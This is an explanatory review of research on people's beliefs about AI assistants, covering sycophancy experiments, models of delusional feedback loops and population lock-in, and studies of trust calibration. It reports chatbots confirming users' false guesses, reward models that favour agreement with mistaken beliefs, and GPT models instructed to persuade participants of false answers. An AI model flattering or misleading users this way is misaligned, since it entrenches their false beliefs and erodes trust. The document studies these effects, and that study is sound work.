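Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on people with a version of Wason's triplet task. They recruited 557 participants online, showed them 2-4-6, and had each work with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for three rounds. In every round, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The rule was simply that all three numbers were even. The groups differed in how the chatbot chose the later sequences:

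| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm. People who got random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the ordinary chatbot. Their confidence fell sharply, which was mostly justified because about 70% of them were still wrong. The chatbot instructed to confirm had to use sequences that obeyed the real rule, so it resembled the truthful flatterer in the simulations. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to praise participants and make them feel clever, and 11.8% of them found the rule. That rate is no lower than with the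 ordinary chatbot, so the choice of examples seems to matter more here than the compliments.

Some of the differences in the table are less certain than they appear. The difference in discovery rates between confirming and contradicting sequences was not statistically significant, and the difference between the ordinary chatbot and contradicting sequences was barely significant on a one-sided test. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. If everyone who dropped out were counted as a failure, the random group's discovery rate would still be roughly a quarter.

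The task was also abstract, with nothing at stake. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the chatbot may have produced confirming examples because it treated a stated guess as a request for illustrations, rather than because it was sycophantic, though the effect on the participant is the same. Contradiction and varied examples both lowered people's confidence, but only varied examples clearly helped them find the answer.

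### What outside evidence changes

In both models, everything the user learns comes through the chatbot. A real Nadia also reads newspapers and talks to her doctor. If she wrongly believes a museum is open, she will find the door locked, however often the assistant has agreed with her. The models therefore fit beliefs that events rarely test, such as a grand theory of physics or a suspicion about a colleague.

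The vaccine model's settings give a rough idea of how many headlines Nadia would need if the evidence were weaker. Suppose she is already sure of the falsehood and her bot always flatters her. Each answer adds as much support for her false belief as one headline would. An independent headline is right 60% of the time and wrong 40%, so on average it removes only a fifth of the support that one answer adds. She would need more than five independent headlines per answer before her belief began to weaken. If the bot flatters but never lies, two per answer are enough. These figures assume that she reads the headlines fairly and doesn't ask the bot to explain them.

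Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add a term for sourced information to a model of this kind. They describe the user's belief by H, the logarithm of her odds on the delusion, so that zero means 50%. When she has no prior leaning either way, H changes at the rate

aH − 2r sinh(H) − kμ

The first term is feedback, and its gain a is the bot's tendency to echo her multiplied by her taste for flattery. The second term is her ordinary scepticism, which pulls her back towards 50% more strongly the further she has moved from it. In the third term, μ is how authentic the bot's sources are and k is how much weight she gives them.

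Without sourced information, H returns to zero as long as a is below 2r. Above that point there are two stable beliefs, one on each side of zero. With r = 0.5 and a = 2, she settles at either 90% or 10%. A steady push from good evidence can move her out of the delusion, but only if kμ is more than about 0.9. Half that push lowers her belief only from 90% to 88%, so someone who saw the weaker evidence fail might wrongly conclude that stronger evidence would fail too. Reducing the feedback to a = 1.5 lowers the push needed to about 0.33.

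In this model, the sourced information reaches the user through the bot, which searches the internet and shows its sources. If the bot chooses sources to suit the user, the evidence term becomes extra feedback. So the remedy works best when the user or someone else checks the sources independently. Ghosh and colleagues didn't fit their parameters to data from people, so the model shows that such thresholds are possible but can't be used to locate any particular person's threshold.

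The conversation models also leave out the bot's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier messages. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) found this tendency to be the strongest influence in 19 users' chat logs.

### From raters' choices to a sycophantic model

The models so far treat the bot's sycophancy as given. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on human preferences increases it. They consider questions in which the user shows a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

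RLHF with the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model has a known ideal solution. It multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The number β measures how hard the developer optimises. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in the rate of agreement equals

covariance(agreement, e^(β × reward)) / average of e^(β × reward)

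with both quantities taken over the original model's answers. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have the higher average value of e^(β × reward). When the developer optimises only gently, this reduces to whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

The next step relates the reward to the raters' bias, defined as the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, averaged over all such pairs. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals this bias. If it can only approximate them, the bias guarantees a gap in favour of agreement only when it exceeds a margin set by the approximation error.

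A mild rater bias can greatly increase how often a model agrees with false beliefs. Suppose the original model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of mixed pairs. If the reward depends only on whether an answer agrees or corrects, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 1, training raises agreement from 30% to 39%. With β = 5, the same rater preferences raise it to 76%. If the original model never agreed with false beliefs, agreement would stay at zero.

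Whether training rewards agreement depends on how strongly raters prefer or reject it, not only on how often they choose it. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are mildly flattering and win 60% of their comparisons, while the other 10% are absurd and win only 1%. Raters then choose agreement 54% of the time, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative, and so is the reward gap. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist however often agreement wins, as long as it sometimes loses badly enough. An audit that reports only how often raters chose agreeable answers could therefore be wrong about whether training encourages or discourages agreement.

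The researchers looked for the gap in three public reward models, using factual questions accompanied by a mistaken suggestion or an unjustified "Are you sure?". For each question they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

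The reward favoured correction on most questions, so preference training doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. The measured gaps may also partly reflect style, because the researchers used different instructions to generate the two sets of answers, and the agreeing ones may have sounded more encouraging. The public reward models were also smaller than the private ones companies often use.

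Raters may favour agreement with a mistake because they share it, or because they like answers that are kind to the user. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that people tend to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs even after allowing for truthfulness. In experiments described by Batista and Griffiths, Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted sycophantic models more. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. If they are right, thumbs-ups from users like Nadia will produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent raters, and a developer could reduce the problem by changing who does the rating.

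### Correcting the reward instead of the rater

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that leaves the raters and their labels alone. During training, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

where m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) among the agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average among the correcting ones. In the example with raters who prefer agreement 60% of the time, the penalty is 0.41, which cancels the reward gap exactly. The model then agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time, as it did before training. Of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the original, this is the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. That should preserve most of the other benefits of training.

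The guarantee is modest, since the 30% remains. For each training question, the developer also needs to know whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer agrees with it. If the developer can't tell which beliefs are false, the penalty would also teach the model to contradict people who are right. Agreement is hard to detect when users only hint at their views, and a model under strong optimisation may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. A simpler version applies one penalty to all questions with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues report that Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in 2024 by using a penalty of this kind to choose among finished answers. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their own correction, so whether it preserves the other benefits in practice is still unknown.

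### When a whole population shares the loop

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that when one AI learns from everybody and everybody learns from it, the loop can entrench a false belief in a whole population. They call this lock-in. People in their model keep getting their own evidence throughout, unlike the isolated users in the conversation models.

In one model, each person estimates a quantity and makes a new, noisy but unbiased measurement of it at every step. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs and reports the result, which each person then combines with their own measurements. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier belief, so they count that belief twice. The AI then learns from their new belief, which includes its own last report.

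Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other side's confidence at face value, and 0.1 means discounting it tenfold. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group almost surely settles on a wrong value if

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

and otherwise reaches the truth. With 100 people and one AI, lock-in follows if both weights are above 0.1. The reason is that measurements add to confidence while echoes multiply it. If both weights are 0.2, each trip through the loop multiplies the echoed confidence by four, or by about a million after ten trips. In the same time, each person's own record has grown only about twentyfold. The group becomes very sure of roughly what its earliest measurements happened to suggest, and later evidence is too light to move it.

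This weakens the hope that outside evidence will always correct a shared error, but the condition is harder to meet than it looks. Qiu and colleagues note that people usually give each voice less weight as a group grows. If the AI takes a simple average, so that each of a million users has a millionth of the influence, the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own. The AI in the model also knows only what its users believe, whereas real systems learn from documents and experiments and can check some answers directly.

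One remedy for double counting is to track where each report came from. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests this on language models. In each of three rounds, a model received one report derived from AI output and repetitions of it from up to three simulated people, with no new evidence. Training the models to recognise inherited reports reduced their drift, and their errors once fresh evidence arrived, by 65–77% in one model family and 79–91% in another. People might also drift less if they could see that five posts and a chatbot's answer all came from one source, but the experiment didn't involve any people.

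### Simulated believers and real chat data

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. They gave 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for the young. Another copy acted as an authority that saw the group's beliefs and sent back a combined view. On every topic, the group's opinions converged near one extreme.

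Parts of the set-up made this result likely. The instructions told the simulated people that the authority was an expert and how much to trust it. The simulated people also had to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words, which rules out most moderate positions. They received no new evidence, so the simulation doesn't test the mathematical model's claim that lock-in can happen while people keep making their own observations. The simulation does show convergence, but it can't show convergence on a falsehood because the topics were mostly matters of opinion.

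The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in each conversation and measured how varied they were, focusing on the 2.5% most connected with morals, politics or religion. If people and AI were reinforcing each other's ideas, variety should fall over time. It fell among GPT-4 users, but on the main measure it rose among GPT-3.5 users.

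They also predicted that the trend would turn downwards whenever a new version of the model, trained on newer human data, replaced the old one. On the main measure, it did so at all three version changes, although other measures gave mixed results at one of them. A separate analysis of the heaviest users, which allowed for differences between individuals, found lower variety after updates on all six measures, but the fall was statistically significant on only two.

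The evidence therefore only partly supports lock-in. Users may have turned to different tasks when a version changed, and the researchers say they don't know why the drops occurred. A narrower range of concepts is also only a proxy for narrower beliefs. People can talk about fewer subjects without becoming surer of anything, and the data don't show whether the ideas that remained were false. Qiu and colleagues propose randomised experiments to identify the cause, for example with a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers for only some users.

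## Experiments that follow people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy over repeated use

To learn how accurate people think an AI is, which chat records don't show, experimenters give them a series of problems and an AI to help, and ask after each problem how likely the AI is to be right next time. Because the experimenters decide how often the AI is right, they can compare each estimate with what the evidence warrants.

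### Learning at half speed

Biswas and colleagues made the most direct comparison with the Beta-binomial benchmark. They gave 240 adults in the United States three tasks each, in random order, all with the same simulated assistant. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, for a total of 7,200 across all participants. In every round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and gave a new estimate of the AI's accuracy.

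Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. In the strictest analysis, estimates moved 5.2 points for every 10 that the benchmark moved. The figure was 4.7 to 4.9 when the researchers kept more of the data or assumed a prior strength for people whose replies didn't reveal one. This shortfall is at the mild end of the range that Edwards estimated in 1968.

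Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. If someone finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher than another person's, they started the next task about 3 points higher. A simpler analysis, which didn't account for people who give high ratings to everything, put the carry-over at 4 points. Once the researchers accounted for what people believed about the AI's accuracy in the previous task, its real accuracy in that task made no further difference, so mistaken impressions carried over just as correct ones did.

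Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task, so they count any carry-over as an error. That seems too strict. A user who finds that an assistant plans trips badly has some reason to doubt its grammar too, because a carelessly built system may be bad at both. Whether a carry-over of 3 points in 10 is too much depends on how strongly accuracy on different tasks is correlated across real systems, which the experiment didn't measure. The carry-over did mislead these participants, whose assistant was three times as accurate with pictures as with grammar.

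Before people saw any answers, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with an estimate of the AI's accuracy that was about 8 points higher. People who scored higher on AI literacy also gave slightly higher estimates. During the tasks, people let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in themselves.

### Reports that do not move

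In August 2026, Biswas and colleagues published a second analysis of the same data that changes the interpretation of the half-speed result. They found that 67.3% of the reported beliefs did not move after an answer, and 76.4% moved by less than five points. The overall slope (how far reports moved for each point the benchmark moved) was 0.494. Among the reports that did move, the slope was 0.949, nearly the full Bayesian rate.

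The researchers warn against concluding that people either ignore an answer or learn from it almost perfectly. They picked out the reports that moved after seeing which ones did, and leaving out the rest can make people seem to learn better than they do.

Suppose Nadia sees several right answers in a row, and by Bayes' rule each should raise her belief by about four points. She learns at half speed, so her belief rises by two points each time, and she adjusts the slider only when it is four points off. She leaves it alone after the first answer, moves it four points after the second, and keeps alternating. Half of her reports don't change, and the others change by the amount Bayes' rule gives for the latest answer. Her slope is 0.5 across all reports and 1 among the reports that change, even though she learned at half speed throughout.

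The reanalysis therefore can't show whether people updated rarely and well, or constantly and too little. The way an experiment collects beliefs may add to the problem. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, cite research suggesting that people's estimates may stay still and then jump because the design makes changing an answer take more effort than leaving it. However, Henckel and colleagues found similar stretches without revision even though they paid people according to their reported beliefs. In a different kind of experiment, reported in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, trust ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 also showed no detectable change over time, and no detectable difference between the groups with increasing and decreasing reliability.

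Some of what Biswas and colleagues found doesn't depend on the selected reports. People were much more likely to change their reports when the result was far from what they expected, which probably explains why the overall slope is as high as it is. If the changes had been spread evenly over all rounds, a third of reports changing with a slope of 0.949 would give an overall slope of only about 0.31. People also changed their reports somewhat more often in the first three rounds of a task (about 37% of the time) than in later ones (29–33%).

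Some participants never moved the slider in all thirty rounds, although the results they saw were as surprising as everyone else's. By the end of a task, their estimates differed from the AI's real accuracy by 30 points on average, compared with 21 points for the others. Rounding to the nearest five or ten can't produce an error that large, but a lack of interest in the slider could.

The researchers also tried to sort the ten-round sequences by the learning rule that fit each one best. "No change at all" was the most common best fit, in 233 of 656 sequences. But when they simulated people who followed a known rule, their method identified the right rule at best 60% of the time, and for most rules less than a fifth of the time. The best-fitting rule is therefore weak evidence of how any one person learns.

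### With and without the right answers

Participants in that experiment saw the correct answer after every round, which users of real assistants rarely do. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test how much this feedback matters.

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered thirty two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer and allowed it to say false things. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. Students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the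 model argued against the student's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched answers.

The second experiment was the same except that students never saw the correct answers. The third, with 420 students, assigned people at random to see them or not. The fourth compared an AI with human advisers. The table gives the share of participants whom the AI persuaded in the fifth conversation:

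| Experiment | Correct answers shown? | Right in all four earlier conversations | Right in half | Wrong in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

When students saw the correct answers, they relied much more on an assistant with a good record than on one with a bad record. The record made no detectable difference when they didn't see the answers. In the third experiment, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 48% of people and the accurate one persuaded 38%, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

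Persuasion was lower in the third experiment because the researchers chose a harder test. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student was unsure about. In the third, it was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The 48% who were persuaded therefore gave up a correct answer they knew, even though the assistant had been wrong on every earlier question.

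The 67% who gave way were also wrong, but their mistake is easier to defend. They had seen the assistant be right four times, including twice when it disagreed with them, before they accepted its wrong answer. Among students who never saw the correct answers, the same assistant misled only 38%. Learning the assistant's record from feedback made people easier to mislead when an otherwise accurate assistant made an error. In ordinary use this would usually do more good than harm, because an assistant with a good record is usually right the next time as well.

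It is hard to say how many of the 61% in the first experiment trusted the assistant too much, because Jones and colleagues didn't ask how firmly students held their starting beliefs, and four errors may not outweigh a firm belief. Suppose a student starts out thinking that the assistant is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if she had already checked ten answers. After four errors, her estimate under the benchmark should be 57%. Students' confidence in their own answers to the fifth question amounted to about a 60% chance of being right, so for this student the choice is close to a toss-up. If her starting belief was worth only two answers, her estimate should have fallen to 27%, and she should have picked the opposite of whatever the assistant recommended.

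### Noticing an error without doubting the system

In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with students who never saw the correct answers, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% of the time if it was arguing for a falsehood. These students resisted about half of the false claims, but in the fifth conversation they were as easy to persuade as students who had heard only true claims.

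Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answers but, without someone to confirm that they were right, not confident enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If people learn this way in ordinary use, a user could reject many of an assistant's mistakes without ever coming to think it less reliable.

Students' opinions of the assistant did not always match how much they relied on it. In the second experiment, they said the accurate assistant made fewer errors than the others, but they relied on all of them equally. In the first, students who had watched the assistant fail four times gave it 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most of them still took its advice. They also rated honest error and deliberate misdirection as about equally likely explanations for the failures, although the researchers had told the assistant to mislead them.

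The third experiment also tested whether these effects required conversation. Some students saw only a message claiming which answer was correct, with no argument. Among those who got feedback, messages with a perfect record persuaded 25% and messages that had always been wrong persuaded 6%. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Students therefore seem to learn about an adviser's record in much the same way whether or not it argues with them. The AI was more persuasive overall when it argued (42%) than when it didn't (17%).

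### Trust that starts high

In the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited adults online and used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5. Some participants discussed the questions with another participant, whom the researchers had also told to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone saw the correct answers. In the first conversation, before either adviser had a record, the AI won 83% of disagreements and the humans won 50%. By the fifth conversation, an AI that had always been right was much more persuasive than one that had been right half the time. A perfect record barely helped the humans, who persuaded 51% with a perfect record and 45% with a mixed one.

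Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in an AI starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. Most of their data fit this conclusion, but the comparison behind it is slightly biased against finding that trust grows, because the AI argued for the truth in most of the first conversations and only half of the last ones. When the researchers compared conversations with an equal mix of true and false positions, a good record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90%. Many of the humans were defending answers they didn't understand. One told a partner that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Such poor reasons may have kept them from getting much credit for being right.

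These experiments differ from everyday use in ways that affect the size of the numbers. The AI was trying to persuade, whereas an ordinary assistant has no instruction to defend its mistakes and might hedge or back down when challenged. Even the AI in these experiments gave up its assigned position in 8% of conversations in the third experiment, which lowered its success. Participants weren't paid for correct answers, and each had only five short conversations in one sitting. The finding that people learn nothing about the AI's record without feedback is based on students at one university using GPT-4.5, but it held in two separate experiments and with both easy and hard final questions.

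### After a few confident errors

Participants in those experiments saw at most four conversations before the test, so they had little chance to show whether trust comes back. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, followed people for sixty questions. The questions were made up, so nobody could know the answers. For each one, participants saw a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence, decided whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their decision. They then found out whether they had won.

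On normal questions, the AI was right 70% of the time and showed more confidence when right (45–85%) than when wrong (20–55%). After ten normal questions, the AI gave one group five wrong answers in a row with 70–100% confidence, followed by 45 normal questions. This group's bets averaged about 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw only normal questions. They also judged correctly whether the AI was right less often (78% against 89%) and earned less.

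The lasting effect was mostly on how much people bet. In a follow-up that varied the number of errors, people who had seen five were again judging the AI correctly 90% of the time after the fortieth question, close to the 92% of people who had seen none, but they still bet 5.3 cents rather than 6.8. One confident error had no clear effect on bets, and three lowered them noticeably. Errors beyond the fifth didn't lower bets further, although total winnings kept falling.

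This caution may not have been a mistake. Before the errors, the AI had always been right when its confidence was above 55%. Then it was wrong five times in a row at that level of confidence, so people had reason to wonder when this would happen again. The bets are also an imperfect measure of trust in the AI. People were betting on their own decision about each answer, so a low bet could mean that they doubted their ability to judge when the AI was right. And because a win paid as much as a loss cost, anyone who only wanted to earn as much as possible should have bet the full 10 cents whenever they thought they were more likely right than wrong, so bets of 5 to 7 cents partly reflect a dislike of losing.

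When the AI was right but showed very low confidence, bets fell less than after confident errors. If the confident errors were all about mathematics, people also bet less on trivia, and vice versa. Bets dropped by 0.9 cents on the type of question with the errors and by 0.5 cents on the other type. This is proportionally more carry-over than Biswas and colleagues found between tasks, perhaps because both types of question were mixed together in the same session.

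### When accuracy returns

Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, tested recovery with a simpler task. Their 89 participants looked at a pattern of blue and orange pixels and estimated the share of each colour. They then saw a machine's recommendation, gave a second estimate, and learned the true answer. The measure of trust was how far people moved towards the machine:

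weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (recommendation − first estimate)

If Nadia first says 50%, the machine recommends 54%, and she changes her estimate to 52%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the recommendation, and 1 means she adopted it.

The machine was accurate at first, became unreliable for twenty trials, and then returned to its original accuracy. Nobody told participants about the changes.

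| Phase | Average error of people's first estimates | Average error of the machine | Weight of advice | Average error of people's second estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 1.58 |
| Unreliable | 2.91 | 5.00 | 0.32 | 2.75 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 1.79 |

Trust only partly recovered. Love and colleagues considered whether people needed the machine less because they had got better at the task. Participants' first estimates had improved slightly, but their second estimates were worse than in the opening phase, so their lower trust was making them less accurate.

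The errors in the table allow a rough estimate of how much weight people should have given the machine. If a person's errors and the machine's were independent, the best weight for the machine would be about 0.95 when it was accurate and a little under 0.3 when it was not. By this estimate, people gave the unreliable machine close to the right weight but relied on the accurate machine far too little, even before they had seen it perform badly.

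### Does averaging explain the partial recovery?

The "averaging" in the study's title means that people blend their own estimate with the machine's. This model fitted most participants better than the alternatives, in which people trust a surprising recommendation more, or less, than one close to their own estimate. It does not describe how people combine their past experiences of the machine.

Still, averaging over past experience is a natural explanation for the partial recovery. If people judged the machine by its whole record and gave every recommendation the same weight, later successes would dilute the bad stretch but never remove it from the average.

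The results don't support the idea that people weigh all their experience with the machine equally. For some participants, the bad stretch covered trials 41 to 60. During that stretch, bad recommendations made up about 20% of all those they had seen so far, on average. During the recovery, the average was about 26%, because the whole bad stretch was now in the record. If participants had weighed all experience equally, they would have trusted the machine slightly less during the recovery than during the bad stretch, but they trusted it a good deal more. Equal weighting also implies that a long good record should soften the fall in trust. Love and colleagues varied when the bad stretch began, and it made no reliable difference.

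Strickland and colleagues describe three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues that support the same conclusion. Students classified ships with an automated adviser whose accuracy changed without warning. Their estimates of its accuracy lagged behind the changes and depended heavily on the most recent results. An equally weighted average can't produce that dependence, because it counts the latest result no more than the first. Strickland and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a model of this kind described some people well but underestimated how quickly others' judgements shifted.

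An average that favours recent results fits the data better. If each new recommendation gets a weight of 7.5% and the older ones fade accordingly, the participants in the example would lose a little under half as much trust, on average, after the repair as during the fault. Love and colleagues' figures give about the same ratio, with a loss of 0.11 after the repair and 0.25 during the fault. So trust may have been on its way to a full recovery when the experiment ended, but averages for whole phases can't distinguish that from permanent damage.

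Love and colleagues suggest another explanation, which they didn't test. Someone who trusts the machine expects every recommendation to be close to the truth, so one wild recommendation contradicts her view. Someone who distrusts it expects scattered recommendations, some of them close by luck, so a good one gives her little reason to change her mind. One result suggests that people need to see the outcome before they lose trust. On the first bad trial, before anyone knew that the recommendation was wrong, the average weight fell only from 0.59 to 0.50, so people mostly followed a strange recommendation from a source that had been good until then.

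### First impressions

Rabin and Schrag's model implies that early errors do lasting damage, while the recency models imply that the damage fades. In one of the ship experiments, the adviser was right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other over the first forty decisions, then 75% for both. Across the series, the students' estimates of its accuracy moved towards 75% but did not fully reach it. This could reflect a lasting first impression, although slow learning alone would produce the same result. The students also gave an estimate after every decision, which tends to make people give more weight to recent evidence.

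Bad first impressions seem to be harder to change than good ones. Love and colleagues describe an experiment from 2000 in which Yaniv and Kleinberger first gave people either accurate or inaccurate advice, then gave everyone advice of average quality. People who had started with accurate advice lowered the weight they gave it by more than the others raised theirs. Hirshleifer and colleagues found the same asymmetry among stock analysts.

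People can still accept many wrong recommendations from an AI that starts out accurate. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians reviewed 21 short patient cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI. The first four recommendations were right, the next two were wrong, and 11 of the 21 were wrong overall. Participants learned after each case whether the AI had been right. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones. Their trust ratings fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale over the series, and only in one of the two sets of cases.

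This looks like a first impression that survived a great deal of contrary evidence, but the design can't confirm it because everybody saw the same good start and there was no group with a bad start for comparison. Participants also judged the recommendations partly on their merits, since they accepted right advice much more often than wrong advice. They may have accepted some of the wrong recommendations because those were convincing.

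How confident an AI usually sounds can also set an expectation that affects how people take its later answers. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game in which they saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I believe it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer. People relied less on these moderately confident phrases when the AI usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded unsure. This resembles the reference-point effect in Hogarth and Einhorn's model. A user may take "I believe" from a normally emphatic assistant as a sign that the answer is less reliable, whether or not it is.

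### Slow learning and sharp reactions

Biswas and colleagues found that people learn about an AI too slowly. This is compatible with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people abandon a good forecaster after seeing it err, since the same person can do both.

When trust is high, an error should change a person's estimate more than a success does. If Nadia has checked only ten answers and estimates 90% accuracy, one error lowers her estimate to 82%, and it takes nine right answers in a row to bring it back. A right answer instead would have raised it by less than one point. Under the benchmark, trust should therefore fall quickly and return slowly, so that pattern alone doesn't show a bias. In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues did find a hint of bias, since reports were slightly less likely to change after a right answer than after an equally surprising wrong one.

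A small change in belief can also cause a large change in reliance. Suppose Nadia thinks the assistant is right about train times 75% of the time and that she would be right 72% of the time without it. After one error, her estimate of the assistant's accuracy should fall to 68%. She updates only half as much as she should, so it falls to 71.5%, but this is still below 72%, so she starts looking up the trains herself. An experimenter who recorded only her choice would conclude that she overreacted, even though she changed her belief too little.

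People may also learn at more than one speed. Strickland and colleagues describe a model in which a person keeps two estimates, one that changes slowly and one that changes quickly. The person normally relies on the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when a result is very surprising. They cite research in which this model described people's estimates of changing probabilities better than a model with a single speed. Learning this way would produce long periods of little change with occasional jumps, much like the reports that Biswas and colleagues collected. However, a person who was slow to move the slider would also produce that pattern.

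All these experiments probably make trust look easier to recover than it is, because participants kept seeing the AI's answers after they had lost trust in it. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, they saw the AI's answer even when they had chosen to answer themselves, so someone who had given up on it still found out when it was right. If Nadia stops asking her assistant about trains, she won't see the nine right answers that ought to restore her trust.

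## Experiments in which an AI's answer strengthens or changes a person's own judgement

Nadia often has her own answer before she asks the assistant, which may then agree or disagree with her. Experimenters study how this affects people's opinions by asking them for a judgement, showing them an AI's answer, and asking for the judgement again.

### After the AI agrees or disagrees

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study self-diagnosis. Each of the 81 participants read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, which gave 648 trials in all. For each one, they chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and then heard an AI recommendation. The researchers had scripted it to agree with the participant's choice in four cases and contradict it in the other four. Participants then chose a diagnosis and rated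 their confidence again.

| | AI agreed | AI contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Participants changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to decide | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

When a recommendation contradicted a participant's diagnosis, average confidence fell only slightly because two opposite changes partly cancelled out. People who kept their diagnosis lost 0.36 points of confidence, while people who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. Half of the recommendations came in a human-like voice and half in a machine-like one. Participants found the human-like voice more trustworthy, but it made no detectable difference to their decisions.

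Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that deference to the AI alone could explain the switching, but they see confirmation bias in the confidence ratings. They argue that someone equally sensitive to confirming and contradicting evidence would lose about as much confidence after a contradiction as they gain after agreement.

### What an unbiased person would have done

That argument overlooks what happens when a person is free to switch. Suppose Nadia thinks the AI picks the right diagnosis 70% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to pick either of the wrong ones. She also considers the two diagnoses she didn't choose equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

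| Nadia's confidence in her first diagnosis | If the AI agrees | If the AI contradicts her |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 76% | She switches and is 67% sure |
| 60% | 88% | She switches and is 54% sure |
| 80% | 95% | She keeps her diagnosis and is 59% sure |

Averaged over the three rows, Nadia's confidence in whatever she now believes rises by 26 points after agreement and hardly changes after a contradiction. This matches the pattern in the experiment, yet Nadia has no bias. She would also never switch after agreement and would have more to think about after a contradiction, so the switching rates and decision times aren't evidence of confirmation bias either.

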